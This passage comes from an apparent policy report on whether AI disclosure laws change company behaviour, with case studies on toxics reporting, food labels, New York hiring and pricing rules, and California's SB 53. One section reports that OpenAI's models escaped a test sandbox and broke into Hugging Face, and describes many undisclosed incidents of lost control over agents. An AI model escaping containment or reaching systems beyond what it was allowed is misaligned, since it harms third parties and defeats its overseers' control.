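After the chemical plant disaster in Bhopal, India, Congress required US factories to publish their toxic emissions every year. The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012) explains that the aim was to inform neighbours, consumers and environmental activists, who would press the polluters to change. Reported releases of more than 300 chemicals fell by more than 45 per cent.

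That figure made the inventory famous, but it can't show how much of the fall the law caused. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* explains that only factories covered by the law have to report, so researchers have no figures for similar factories outside it. Some of the fall might have happened anyway as factories modernised or other pollution laws tightened.

Still, there are signs that companies felt some pressure. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* summarises earlier research in which polluting firms' share prices did abnormally badly. Weil and colleagues also report that some managers cut pollution early.

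Companies reported the weight of the chemicals they released, not the danger, and the pressure mainly reduced the weight. In *Information Disclosure Policy*, Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp found that states lowered the total pounds of chemicals released by selecting and publicising the data for their own factories, but this had little effect on health risks. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that when the Environmental Protection Agency added chemicals to the list, large firms cut their total emissions but did not significantly cut the particularly harmful ones. Private firms and plants near their headquarters did more to reduce those.

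Companies can also move pollution to places the law doesn't cover. American power plants have to report their greenhouse gases only if they emit more than 25,000 tons. Companies that owned plants both above and below that threshold reduced emission rates at the plants that had to report and increased them by 25 to 60 per cent at the others, according to the Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants*. Employers can sidestep New York City's hiring-tool law more easily, by giving the software's score less weight.

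### Trans fat, sesame and the rest of the food label

US regulators do little to check food labels. The government standardised nutrition labels in 1973, but two agencies with different rules now share oversight, and hundreds of thousands of label claims are on the market. Shen and colleagues report that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Both agencies stopped random testing, even though it had exposed many inaccurate labels in 1994.

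The trans fat line on the same label seems to have worked well. American manufacturers have had to list trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, since January 2006. Many of them replaced partially hydrogenated oils, its main source, with other oils. The FDA estimated in 2015 that Americans' consumption of trans fat had fallen by about 78 per cent between 2003 and 2012, and it named the label and the new recipes as key factors. Lawsuits, bad publicity and a New York City ban in restaurants also contributed.

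The label gave manufacturers a clear target. A serving with less than half a gram of trans fat could be labeled "0 g", so a biscuit maker that changed its oil could advertise the result, while a rival that kept the old oil had to print a higher number. Shoppers did not need to understand the chemistry, and only a few had to switch brands before manufacturers responded. Weak inspection probably mattered less because any competent laboratory can measure the trans fat in a biscuit. The label did not remove all trans fat from food, and in 2015 the FDA decided that food makers could no longer treat partially hydrogenated oils as safe, which amounted to a ban.

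Sesame labeling had the opposite effect. Since January 2023, American manufacturers have had to declare sesame as a major allergen. A bakery that uses it in some products has to clean its equipment carefully to keep traces out of the others. Some companies found it cheaper to add a little sesame flour to bread that had never contained it and list sesame on the label. This complied with the law but left people with sesame allergies fewer foods to choose from. Shen and colleagues attribute the over-reporting to companies being less likely to face a penalty for declaring too much than for declaring too little.

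AI notices create a similar imbalance. A company that attaches "may contain AI-generated content" to everything it publishes runs little legal risk, but its readers learn nothing about any particular item.

### Disclosures that made things worse

In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested what happens when an adviser discloses a conflict of interest. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers could examine the jar closely, but some earned more if the participant guessed too high. When those advisers had to reveal how they were paid, they recommended even higher figures. The participants allowed for some bias, but not enough, so they made worse guesses and the advisers made more money.

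Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the participants to discount the advice, or because the warning made them feel entitled to. The disclosure changed the advisers' behaviour more than the listeners'. The experiment used jars of coins, so its result may not apply to medicine or finance, and disclosing a motive doesn't always backfire. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, revealing a chatbot's instructions halved its persuasive effect. But their chatbot could not respond by arguing harder, whereas a human adviser could, and a company could rewrite its bot to do so.

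Published ratings can also lead companies to avoid customers who would lower their scores. Ho and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dranove and others which found that report cards on heart surgery reduced overall welfare because of how hospitals selected patients. A surgeon who avoids the sickest people will have a better record without operating any better. After report cards appeared for nursing homes, patients chose higher-rated ones, but the effect was "minimal".

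Phillip Leslie, who studied the Los Angeles restaurant grades, doubted that similar grades would work for health insurers. Some customers want the lowest price and others want the best care at any price, so a single grade would mean different things to them. Insurers might also concentrate on whatever the grade measured, he told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005).

### Which conditions AI notices meet

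The notices that changed company behaviour contained a simple measure that readers could compare, such as a restaurant's grade or a biscuit's trans-fat content. These fit on a card or a single line, unlike privacy policies or the 50 different disclosure forms that Shen and colleagues count in federal home lending. The measure also has to track the harm, or companies will reduce the pounds of chemicals they release rather than the danger those chemicals pose.

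Notice laws achieve more when readers or companies have an alternative. Diners could choose another restaurant, and food makers could buy another oil. The company's alternative may matter more, because a manufacturer with a cheap substitute can improve its product before it loses many customers.

Notice laws also need someone to check what companies disclose. In Los Angeles, health inspectors rather than restaurants assigned the grades. Competitors and laboratories could check trans-fat figures, even though the FDA seldom did. Breach laws seem to have worked better where companies had to notify a regulator, and the GDPR's effects lasted longest where regulators monitored compliance.

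Finally, the disclosed fact has to cost the company something. This condition is dangerous without the previous one. A company may improve its product to avoid the cost, but it will probably hide the fact if that is cheaper.

These conditions come from a handful of cases, and no study has tested them against one another. They overlap with the six that Fung, Graham and colleagues listed, but give more weight to whether anyone checks the disclosure and whether an unfavorable fact hurts the organization disclosing it. The table applies them to the main kinds of AI notice.

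| AI notice | Can readers compare products? | Does the reader have an alternative? | Can someone check it? | Is the fact costly to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot label | No, every bot has the same label | Sometimes, if a person is available | Partly, by questioning the bot | Little, where users already know |
| Label on AI-made content | No | Yes, readers can skip the item | Partly, with detection tools | Yes, it can reduce trust |
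| Notice that an employer uses AI in hiring | No | Rarely | Only with the employer's records | Little |
| New York City's bias audit of hiring tools | Yes, through the impact ratio | Rarely | An auditor tests the tool, but the employer decides whether the law applies | Yes, a low ratio could help a plaintiff |
| New York's price notice | No, it omits what others paid | Often, another shop | Only with the shop's pricing records | Some |
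| Training-data summary | Hardly, since companies choose the detail | Rarely | Hardly at all from outside | Yes, it may invite copyright claims |
| Frontier-model safety framework | Hardly, since each developer writes its own | Not for the public at risk | The attorney general can compare it with the developer's conduct | Yes, if its promises are specific |

None of them meets all four conditions. The chatbot label is closest to the notices that people can easily understand, but it gives a company no way to improve by degrees. A food maker could cut trans fat from three grams to zero and keep selling biscuits. A company can remove a chatbot label only by replacing the chatbot with a person, which is a much larger step and may not serve customers better.

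Labels on AI-made content and summaries of training data reveal facts that hurt companies, and compliance is poorly checked. Companies can avoid the harm by leaving off the label or writing a vague summary, as some developers have done under AB 2013. Heavier fines would help only if someone could show that the label was missing or the summary was wrong.

The price notice could meet more of the conditions if it gave the usual price beside the customer's own. Shoppers could then compare shops by how much they charged above the usual price, and a shop could improve its figure by narrowing the gap. Someone would still have to check the usual price against the shop's records.

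New York City's bias audit already has a comparable number, and an employer can improve it by changing or replacing its tool, much as food makers changed their oil. But the employer also decides whether the law covers its tool. Los Angeles restaurants could not make that decision for themselves, because the county sent inspectors to every kitchen.

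## Whether notice laws change what companies deploy

Notice laws seem to have changed companies' disclosures and paperwork more than their products. The New York City employers who reportedly gave up AI hiring tools did so to avoid an audit, and the grocery-delivery company Instacart ended its pricing experiments after a press investigation. Posting a notice usually costs too little to make a company reconsider a product, and when a notice would be expensive, the company can often avoid it for less.

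### A company's options and a simple test

A company that faces a notice law can post the notice, argue that the law doesn't cover it, ignore the law, stop using the AI tool, or change the tool. If the company cares only about money, disclosure pays when

C + L < p × F

C is the cost of preparing the disclosure, L is the expected cost of the lawsuits and lost customers it invites, p is the chance that an enforcer catches the company without one, and F is the fine. Giving up the tool pays only if the tool is worth less than both the cost of disclosing (C + L) and the expected fine for not disclosing (pF). Changing the tool pays if the change costs less than it saves by lowering L or taking the tool outside the law.

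Under New York City's hiring-tool law, a violation that lasts a year could cost between $182,500 (365 days at $500) and $547,500 (365 days at $1,500). California's training-data law, AB 2013, carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. A court would have to decide whether a missing summary is one violation or many, so the table shows both. Nobody knows the chance of being caught, so the three detection rates are assumptions.

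| Violation | Full fine | Expected fine at 1% detection | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, one year at $500 a day | $182,500 | $1,825 | $18,250 | $91,250 |
| New York City, one year at $1,500 a day | $547,500 | $5,475 | $54,750 | $273,750 |
| California, one violation | $2,500 | $25 | $250 | $1,250 |
| California, one violation for each of 100,000 users | $250 million | $2.5 million | $25 million | $125 million |

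Suppose, using invented figures, that a New York employer would pay $20,000 for a bias audit and expects the published results to add $30,000 to its legal costs. Disclosure would then be cheaper on average than breaking the law only if the chance of being caught is above 9 per cent at the highest fine, or 27 per cent at the lowest. The real chance was probably far below that in the law's first year. The city told Columbia News Service that it had received no complaints, and it had brought no enforcement actions (*City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024).

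If a notice cost $1,000 in all, posting it would save an employer money at any detection rate above about half of one per cent, even at the lowest fine. Although notices cost less than audits, the Cornell students found fewer of them. Some employers may have emailed their notices instead of posting them. But an employer that posts a notice on its careers page also admits that the law covers its tool. This draws attention to a missing audit, so posting can cost the employer more than the notice itself.

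California's fine for a single violation is trivial for a large developer, and Shen and colleagues argue that not publishing a summary can be rational because a full one might invite copyright claims. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic posted summaries anyway. The inequality can explain this too, because AB 2013 lets developers choose how much detail to give, and a vague summary keeps L close to zero.

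New York State's price-notice law looks much tougher, but it gives companies a chance to comply before they can be fined. The National Retail Federation's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) calculates that showing one product to 1,000 customers without the notice could cost a shop $1 million. However, the attorney general must first send a letter, and can seek penalties only if the company fails to correct the problem by her deadline. A company that plans to comply as soon as the letter arrives therefore faces an expected fine of roughly zero, however likely it is to be caught.

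The inequality leaves out companies that obey the law because it is the law. It also counts the fine as the only consequence of being caught, though a company can lose customers too. Both omissions make ignoring a notice law look more attractive than it is.

### What it costs to post a notice

The best record of what it takes to add a chatbot notice is *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), a study of a small start-up that makes AI software for industrial training. The company had about ten people in development and related roles, and it prepared early for the EU's AI Act. In November 2025, eight of its staff spent 90 minutes sorting 14 of the Act's requirements, and the company began work on them over the next eight weeks.

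One requirement, Article 50(1), was to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The company checked its chatbot and found that the feature's name echoed a well-known chatbot, a common AI icon appeared beside it, and an opening message warned that AI can make mistakes. It judged that this was enough. Checking and documenting this took about two hours, and the company did not change the product.

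Other duties took longer. Three developers and the company's AI governance officer spent about eight hours drawing diagrams of the software's architecture, which covered only part of the Act's documentation requirement. Building a system to log what the AI does took 32 hours. The logging changed how the company worked, because engineers could now trace errors customers reported instead of relying on the customers' descriptions. But the developers had wanted such a system anyway, and the documentation and logging requirements apply to high-risk AI, which the company doesn't make.

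This example covers one willing company. Jarvers was its AI governance officer, and no regulator checked the conclusion. A business whose bot passes for human would have to add a sentence disclosing that it is a bot, but it wouldn't have to change the model. The start-up's plans for Article 50(2), the duty to mark AI-made content, were closer to a redesign and included recording where each piece of content came from and who had edited it.

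Lost customers can cost more than staff time. Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, requires creators to disclose their use of AI when they submit a project, and says it may suspend those who don't. *How to Disclose?* (2026) found that projects that disclosed AI use raised money significantly less successfully than similar projects. The estimate assumes that creators told the truth. If some hid their AI use, their projects would be in the comparison group and the measured penalty would be too small.

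A penalty like that gives creators a reason to stop using AI or to hide it. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) treats these choices as linked, since a platform's disclosure rule can affect whether creators adopt AI. The Kickstarter comparison measures how projects that disclosed AI use fared, so it can't show how many creators stopped using AI.

Retailers fear a similar penalty from New York's price notice. The National Retail Federation's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) describes a company that sells lice treatments and offers their buyers a discount on a product that prevents lice. The discounted price would have to carry a notice that an algorithm set it using personal data. The retailers expect shoppers to conclude, wrongly, that the company used their race or income to charge them more, and the complaint predicts damage to sales and customer loyalty. The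 federation made these predictions before the law applied, while trying to block it.

The retailers also say they would need software to work out which customers are in New York. A small shop might find it cheaper to stop offering the discount there. The notice law would then have removed a feature, although customers would pay more. Jacobs reported in *Online shoppers in New York are seeing a new warning* that the required notice was appearing beside prices by the Black Friday sales of November 2025, so at least some shops chose to comply.

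### Staying outside the law

Arguing that a notice law doesn't apply is often cheaper than posting the notice or risking a fine. Most of the employers that answered the Cornell researchers said New York City's law didn't apply to them. Employers that avoid the law by giving the software's score less weight do change how they use the tool, but this may not change whom they hire.

Instacart gave a similar answer about prices. On 8 January 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked the company about experiments in which shoppers saw different prices for the same groceries. An Instacart spokesperson told PYMNTS that the tests never used personal, demographic or behavioural data to set prices, and that the company believed it complied fully with the law (*New York Demands Information From Instacart About Algorithmic Pricing Experiments*). James also objected that the company's existing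 disclosures were behind fine print and not near the prices.

The price law's exemptions give companies other ways to avoid the notice. A ride-hailing company doesn't need a notice if it calculates fares from location data alone, but it does if it also uses a customer's purchase history. The company might stop using purchase history, which supporters of the law would welcome. Some subscription prices are also exempt, so a retailer might instead rewrite its membership contract and keep using the same data.

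### Employers that stopped using hiring tools

The clearest reports of companies withdrawing AI tools come from New York City. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, told Columbia News Service that some employers had stopped using AI processes in response to the city's hiring-tool law. Paradox.ai, which sells recruiting software, said many of its clients had contacted it with concerns.

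The law probably caused some of these withdrawals, since the employers gave it as their reason and the timing fits. But the evidence is second-hand and neither names the employers nor counts them. Employers that consult a large law firm are more cautious than most, and they may have worried about discrimination lawsuits even without the new law. The inequality implies that an employer that expected little enforcement would have kept its tool, so the withdrawals came from employers that took the law seriously or overestimated the risk.

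Columbia News Service reported that two of the 25 companies on a public tracker of audits in 2024 had taken their audits down. Those companies may have stopped using their tools or only stopped publishing audits, and the same is true of employers that had an audit in 2023 but no new one in 2024.

Even if the law caused the withdrawals, the notice requirement probably wasn't the reason. The employers in the 2024 report wanted to avoid the audits. Since the law doesn't require a company to drop a tool that does badly in an audit, they were avoiding the expense, the publicity or the legal risk of having the figures. The notice requirement might matter to a company hiring in a hurry, because it imposes a wait of ten business days.

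Withdrawing the software is not always an improvement, either. Schulman's clients in finance had hoped it would find candidates they had missed by recruiting through alumni networks and word of mouth.

### Prices and training data

Instacart's experiments are the most prominent case of a company changing its pricing while a notice law was in force, but the order of events suggests the notice had little to do with the change.

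- On 10 November 2025 New York's price-notice law took effect, and the experiments continued.
- On 9 December Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups published an investigation of them.
- On 17 December Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry. At least a dozen members of Congress sent letters in the two weeks after the investigation appeared.
- On 22 December Instacart ended the experiments, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*.
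- On 8 January 2026 New York's attorney general wrote to the company.

If Instacart is right that it used no personal data, the notice law never applied to these tests. If the attorney general is right, the company hid the notice where few shoppers would find it. Either way, shoppers reading a notice can't be why Instacart ended the tests. The law may have added some pressure, because continuing would have meant arguing with New York about whether it applied. But the company ended the tests across its platform, not only in New York, and it still lets retailers and food brands test promotions and discounts on different customers.

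Delta Air Lines backed away from a similar idea without any required notice. According to EPIC's *Surveillance Pricing*, the public backlash came after the airline's president told investors that it planned to use personal data in pricing. In both cases the public reacted to a specific and surprising fact. New York's required sentence is less specific, and it stops being surprising once it appears beside thousands of prices.

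EPIC also reports that New York's act prohibits the use of protected-class data, such as ethnicity, in addition to requiring the notice. The act is therefore not a notice-only law, although its disclosure duty alone would be. If a retailer removed ethnicity from its pricing software, the prohibition would be a likelier cause than the notice.

There is no sign yet that AB 2013 has changed what training data developers collect. Shen and colleagues warn that disclosure rules can prompt evasion instead. A developer might relabel or reprocess a dataset, or choose which datasets to describe, without reducing its use of sensitive material. Its summary could then improve from year to year while the model trained on much the same data.

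### How a study could show an effect

A study of deployment has to measure companies' use of AI rather than the notices they post. It also needs a comparison group, because AI use is growing quickly. In an invented example, the share of large employers using scoring software rises from 30 to 34 per cent in New York City after the hiring law, and from 30 to 40 per cent in similar cities. The law could then have held back adoption by about six points even though use rose. Researchers could get real figures from software vendors' client lists or a confidential survey. The effect would be harder to detect if national employers used the same system everywhere, and the study would measure the combined effect of the law's audit and notice requirements.

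Prices are easier to observe. Researchers could set up matched shopping accounts in New York and New Jersey, buy the same items from the same websites, and compare how much prices vary among customers within each state. They would need prices from before November 2025 to show that New York's notice caused any difference. New York's legislature passed a broad ban on personalised pricing in June 2026, and according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026), the governor has until 31 December to act on it. If the ban takes effect, researchers could also compare the same shops' prices under the notice and under the ban.

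In the EU, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish training-data summaries since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them until August 2026. If the summaries became more detailed after that date, the threat of a fine would be a likely reason. Researchers would need the developers' own records to learn whether training changed too.

An attorney general could run the strongest test by sending a reminder of the price law to a random half of the online shops that might fall under it. Before and after the letters went out, researchers would check both groups for notices and use test accounts to see whether prices differed between customers. Because the letters were assigned at random, any later difference between the groups could be attributed to them. If the shops that received letters added the notice but kept personalising prices, the letters would have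 improved compliance without changing their pricing.

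## Whether notice laws build regulators' ability to act

A notice law could strengthen the agency that enforces it by providing staff who understand AI, practice in writing rules, an inventory of the systems in use, reports of incidents, and grounds to sue over false statements. So far these gains have come mainly from provisions that legislators added to the notice requirement, such as a new office or a registration fee. Laws that only require telling customers or job applicants about AI have given agencies very little.

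### New York City's agency after two years

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) started with more legal power and technical help than most enforcers of AI notice laws have. Local Law 144, the city's hiring-tool law, lets DCWP seek fines for each day of a violation, and the department had arranged technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, an elected official whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025.

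According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the auditors interviewed officials, rechecked some of DCWP's work and made test complaints to 311, the city's information line. DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of the test calls never reached DCWP, and *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, says that three of 12 did. With only 12 calls, the true share of misrouted calls could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 95 per cent. The line advised one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The blog post also reports that DCWP received two complaints in two years.

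This fault mattered a great deal because DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. An applicant who suspected that software had scored her still had to get her complaint through 311.

DCWP checked 32 companies without waiting for complaints and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. One company may account for several of these. These companies should have been the easiest to check, because Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had already listed them as having published audits. The review could not catch an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing.

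Lack of expertise explains only part of this. DCWP had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but did not use it, and it did not consult the technology office about possible violations. It told the auditors that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited, and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But DCWP found only one problem where the auditors suspected 17, so it would have seen little non-compliance even if there was a lot.

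The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCWP accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, staff training, better tracking of complaints and more use of the technology office. It also agreed to check that employers renew their audits each year, to interview employers and to ask for demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations other than through complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 suspected violations.

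DCWP's promises had produced little visible change by the summer. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), published in late August, discusses the audit at length but mentions no new enforcement action. It warns employers that enforcement could tighten quickly if DCWP keeps its promises. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a public report on how automated decision tools affect employees. After three years of audits and notices, the council evidently still lacked information about those effects.

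### Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy

Utah created its disclosure duty and a new AI office in the same 2024 act, SB 149. The state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the duty, so it did not depend on the office. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) records that the office opened in May 2024, hired a director and a policy team, surveyed licensed professionals and began drafting legislation. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) changed the office's duties but appropriated no money.

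The office can sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements, which temporarily relax state law for a company that tests an AI product under supervision, according to Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director*. For example, a company whose software does work that the law reserves for licensed professionals could try it on a limited number of customers, on agreed terms. The Utah Legislature requires the office to report each year to a legislative committee on its agreements, findings and recommended laws. According to an AI-generated summary from the Better Utah Institute, the 2026 act also requires regular audits of participants and allows two 12-month extensions instead of one.

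These agreements show officials how an AI system behaves in use, which DCWP seldom saw. The company has a reason to cooperate because it wants the exemption. But a company with something to hide will not apply, so officials may learn most about the most careful firms.

The office's research probably influenced Utah's later laws. Recording Law's *Utah AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026) counts five more AI bills in 2025. Among other changes, they narrowed the disclosure duty, regulated mental-health chatbots and postponed the expiry of the 2024 act. The narrower duty mainly relieved licensed professionals, whom the office had surveyed the year before. If the survey led to that change, better information produced a lighter rule for professionals in the same year that the state adopted a stricter one for mental-health chatbots.

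The office has also gained skill in evaluating AI, though not the AI that private companies sell. StateScoop describes the office's year-long project with the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation, on how to evaluate the state government's own systems.

### Practice in writing rules

Illinois's Department of Human Rights started this work and then stalled. HB 3773, the state's employment law, leaves the department to decide the timing, content and delivery of the AI notice. The department published draft rules that would have required much more than a statement that the employer uses AI, and it scheduled a hearing. By 16 June 2026 it had postponed the rules, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. Employers have had to notify their staff since January without official instructions on what the notice must contain.

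The EU's AI Office has made more progress. Article 50 of the AI Act left many details open, so the European Commission had to decide, for example, when it is obvious that a person is dealing with a machine. The AI Office began work on the code of practice for AI-made content in November 2025, nine months before the duties took effect. One group of independent experts worked on the marks that developers embed, and another on the labels that deployers display.

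The guidelines and the code give the AI Office definite standards to hold companies to. The code also helps officials choose whom to question, because companies that don't sign it can expect more requests for information. Shen and colleagues note that the Commission's July 2025 guidance on training data had already told developers what to put in their summaries, where to publish them and by what date. California's training-data law, AB 2013, gives no agency the job of issuing such guidance.

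Article 50 alone did not produce this capacity, however. The Commission set up the AI Office to carry out the whole AI Act, including its substantive rules for powerful models. The notice duties have applied only since August, too recently for most investigations to have ended in a fine.

### An inventory of systems

Most AI notices go to individuals, so the regulator never receives a copy. From October 2027, Connecticut's SB 5 will require employers to tell applicants and staff the trade name of an automated decision tool, the kinds of personal data it analyses and where the data come from. An agency that collected these notices could list which employers use which tools, but according to the Washington Legal Foundation's description of the law, employers owe them to the people the tool assesses.

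Even an inventory required by law may have gaps if companies or agencies report their own tools. New York City publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its departments use. City & State (2026) reports that the March 2026 edition included a record number, but that the state comptroller had criticised the city for relying on departments to report their own tools. Departments may therefore have used more AI, or only reported more of it. Compiling such a list for private employers would be much harder, because they could face fines or lawsuits over what they reported.

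California's register of data brokers works better because it gives brokers a simple duty and names an agency to enforce it. Brokers must register and pay an annual fee, which funds the register and a system for deleting people's data. Shen and colleagues report that the state's privacy agency has brought actions against brokers that did neither. The agency can prove from its own records that a broker has not registered, without examining how the company's software works, but Shen and colleagues warn that such cases can still be costly and may fail.

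### Reports of dangerous incidents

California's frontier-model law, SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The public does not see these reports. The office must publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in 2027, so outsiders do not yet know how many reports it has received. New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force.

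The biggest known incident of 2026 fell outside SB 53's reporting duty. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that more work remains.

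OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, but a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more information, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena on 30 September. According to his complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those figures are right, OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed about a third of the incidents.

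A lower reporting threshold would have brought more reports to the state earlier. It would also have produced many reports of minor failures, so the emergency office would have needed staff who could tell a serious escape from a trivial one.

### A false statement to sue over

When a company publishes a promise, outsiders can compare its conduct with that promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3 Codex model. OpenAI disputed the claim (Fortune, 2026). The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of developers.

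Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Xinhua's account describes claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both far older than any AI notice, and does not mention SB 53. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive and cites research that OpenAI itself published. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

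The possible penalty depends on which law is used. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. If a court counted each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law would be about $265,000.

53 × $2,500 × 2 = $265,000

The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost it far more.

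Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 without relying on an AI notice law either. The state brought claims under its deceptive-practices act and for negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). In the complaint, the Florida Office of the Attorney General says it has personal knowledge of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else on "information and belief". Public statements are useful evidence because a state can quote them before it has obtained any internal documents.

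These lawsuits suggest that notice laws add little where a company already makes public statements about safety, because general consumer law covers false claims. The laws could add more where a company would otherwise stay silent. They may matter more in future, because developers that see California quote OpenAI's voluntary reports against the company have a reason to publish fewer of their own.

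A chatbot label gives a prosecutor far fewer grounds to sue. "You are talking to an AI" is true whenever the label is on an AI, however badly the AI behaves, so a prosecutor could sue over a missing label but couldn't argue that the label was false.

The main laws have produced few public enforcement actions.

| Law | Enforcer | Public record so far |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring-tool law | DCWP | One problem found among 32 companies; few actions by June 2025 |
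| New York's price notice | Attorney general | A request to Instacart for information in January 2026 |
| Illinois employment law | Department of Human Rights and the courts | Rules on the notice postponed |
| California's training-data law | None named | The state has defended the law against xAI |
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general | A watchdog's allegation, on which the office would not comment |
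| New York's RAISE Act | Attorney general | Duties begin in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | National authorities and the AI Office | Guidelines and a code of practice |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Science ministry | A promise of no fines for at least the first year |

### Laws with no enforcer or penalty

When a law names no enforcer, no official has a reason to ask for staff, open a complaints line or write guidance. Without investigations, officials don't learn which excuses companies make or what evidence a court will accept. California's AB 2013 names no enforcer, and Shen and colleagues add that the state's government has little expertise in AI, so any enforcement would take a lot of resources.

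Many proposals to label AI-made content include no penalty. Of the 43 documents that Fábrega and colleagues studied, 22 mentioned no penalty, 13 set fines and eight relied on penalties in another statute. Most were failed bills, so the figures reflect what legislators proposed more than what companies face. Four of the documents only ordered agencies to develop standards, which leaves nothing for a company to violate. If those four are among the 22, 18 of the other 39, or 46 per cent, imposed a duty with no stated penalty.

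A stated penalty would not have made all of these duties enforceable. In 26 documents, including five of the seven that became law, the duty to disclose falls on the people who use AI tools, who far outnumber the companies that make them. Fábrega and colleagues also point out that no method can identify AI-made content with certainty. An agency would have to prove both that AI had made an unlabelled picture and that the law covered the person who posted it.

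### Whether regulators should start with information

Utah's officials defend gathering information first. KSL's *'Trust in technology'* reports that when the state opened its AI office, Margaret Busse, the head of the Department of Commerce, said its three aims were to encourage innovation, protect the public, and "observe and learn." On this view, officials who regulate a new technology before they understand it will ban harmless uses and miss harmful ones. Disclosure is an easy way to begin, and it commits the state to little if its first guess is wrong.

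Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues challenge this view in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). Shen and colleagues summarise the paper as warning that disclosure rules may be feasible and inexpensive to adopt yet give consumers no protection they can act on. They add that enforcing disclosure can draw effort away from policing worse practices. DCWP faces a similar choice because it also enforces the city's sick-leave law. If a proper review of one company's bias audit took a day, one investigator would need more than six weeks to review all 32.

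New York City's Local Law 144 is weak evidence for that warning, though, because DCWP spent too little effort on the law to take much away from its other work. The city's restaurant grading, which Shen and colleagues cite, is better evidence. An agency with a small budget can fail by neglecting the notices or by checking them at the expense of more serious cases.

Starting with information makes the most sense when it reaches officials who have time to use it. Utah's agreements inform officials about a few volunteers, and SB 53 informs them about a few very serious incidents. Chatbot labels and hiring notices do not inform officials, because a business can comply for years without any of them learning what its system does. Shen and colleagues recommend that a disclosure law name one lead agency, fund it adequately, and set penalties in proportion to the violation. They also recommend that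 companies file their disclosures in a common format on a single website, where journalists and researchers could help check them.

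## Whether notice laws displace stronger rules

A notice law can displace a stronger rule in three ways. A legislature can replace the stronger rule with a disclosure requirement, as Colorado largely did in 2026. It can pass a notice law, treat the subject as settled, and reject further rules. Or a national government can adopt a disclosure rule that preempts, or overrides, stronger state laws.

Many supporters of notice laws expect them to lead to stronger rules rather than displace them. They reason that once companies and officials are used to one modest rule, the next bill can require more. The Concept Art Association had this in mind when it called California's training-data bill a "first stone". American states have now passed enough AI laws to provide examples that support both views.

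### Colorado's first AI act

In May 2024, Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first comprehensive state AI law. It covered "high-risk" AI, meaning software that plays a substantial part in decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing. The law required companies that built or used such software to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

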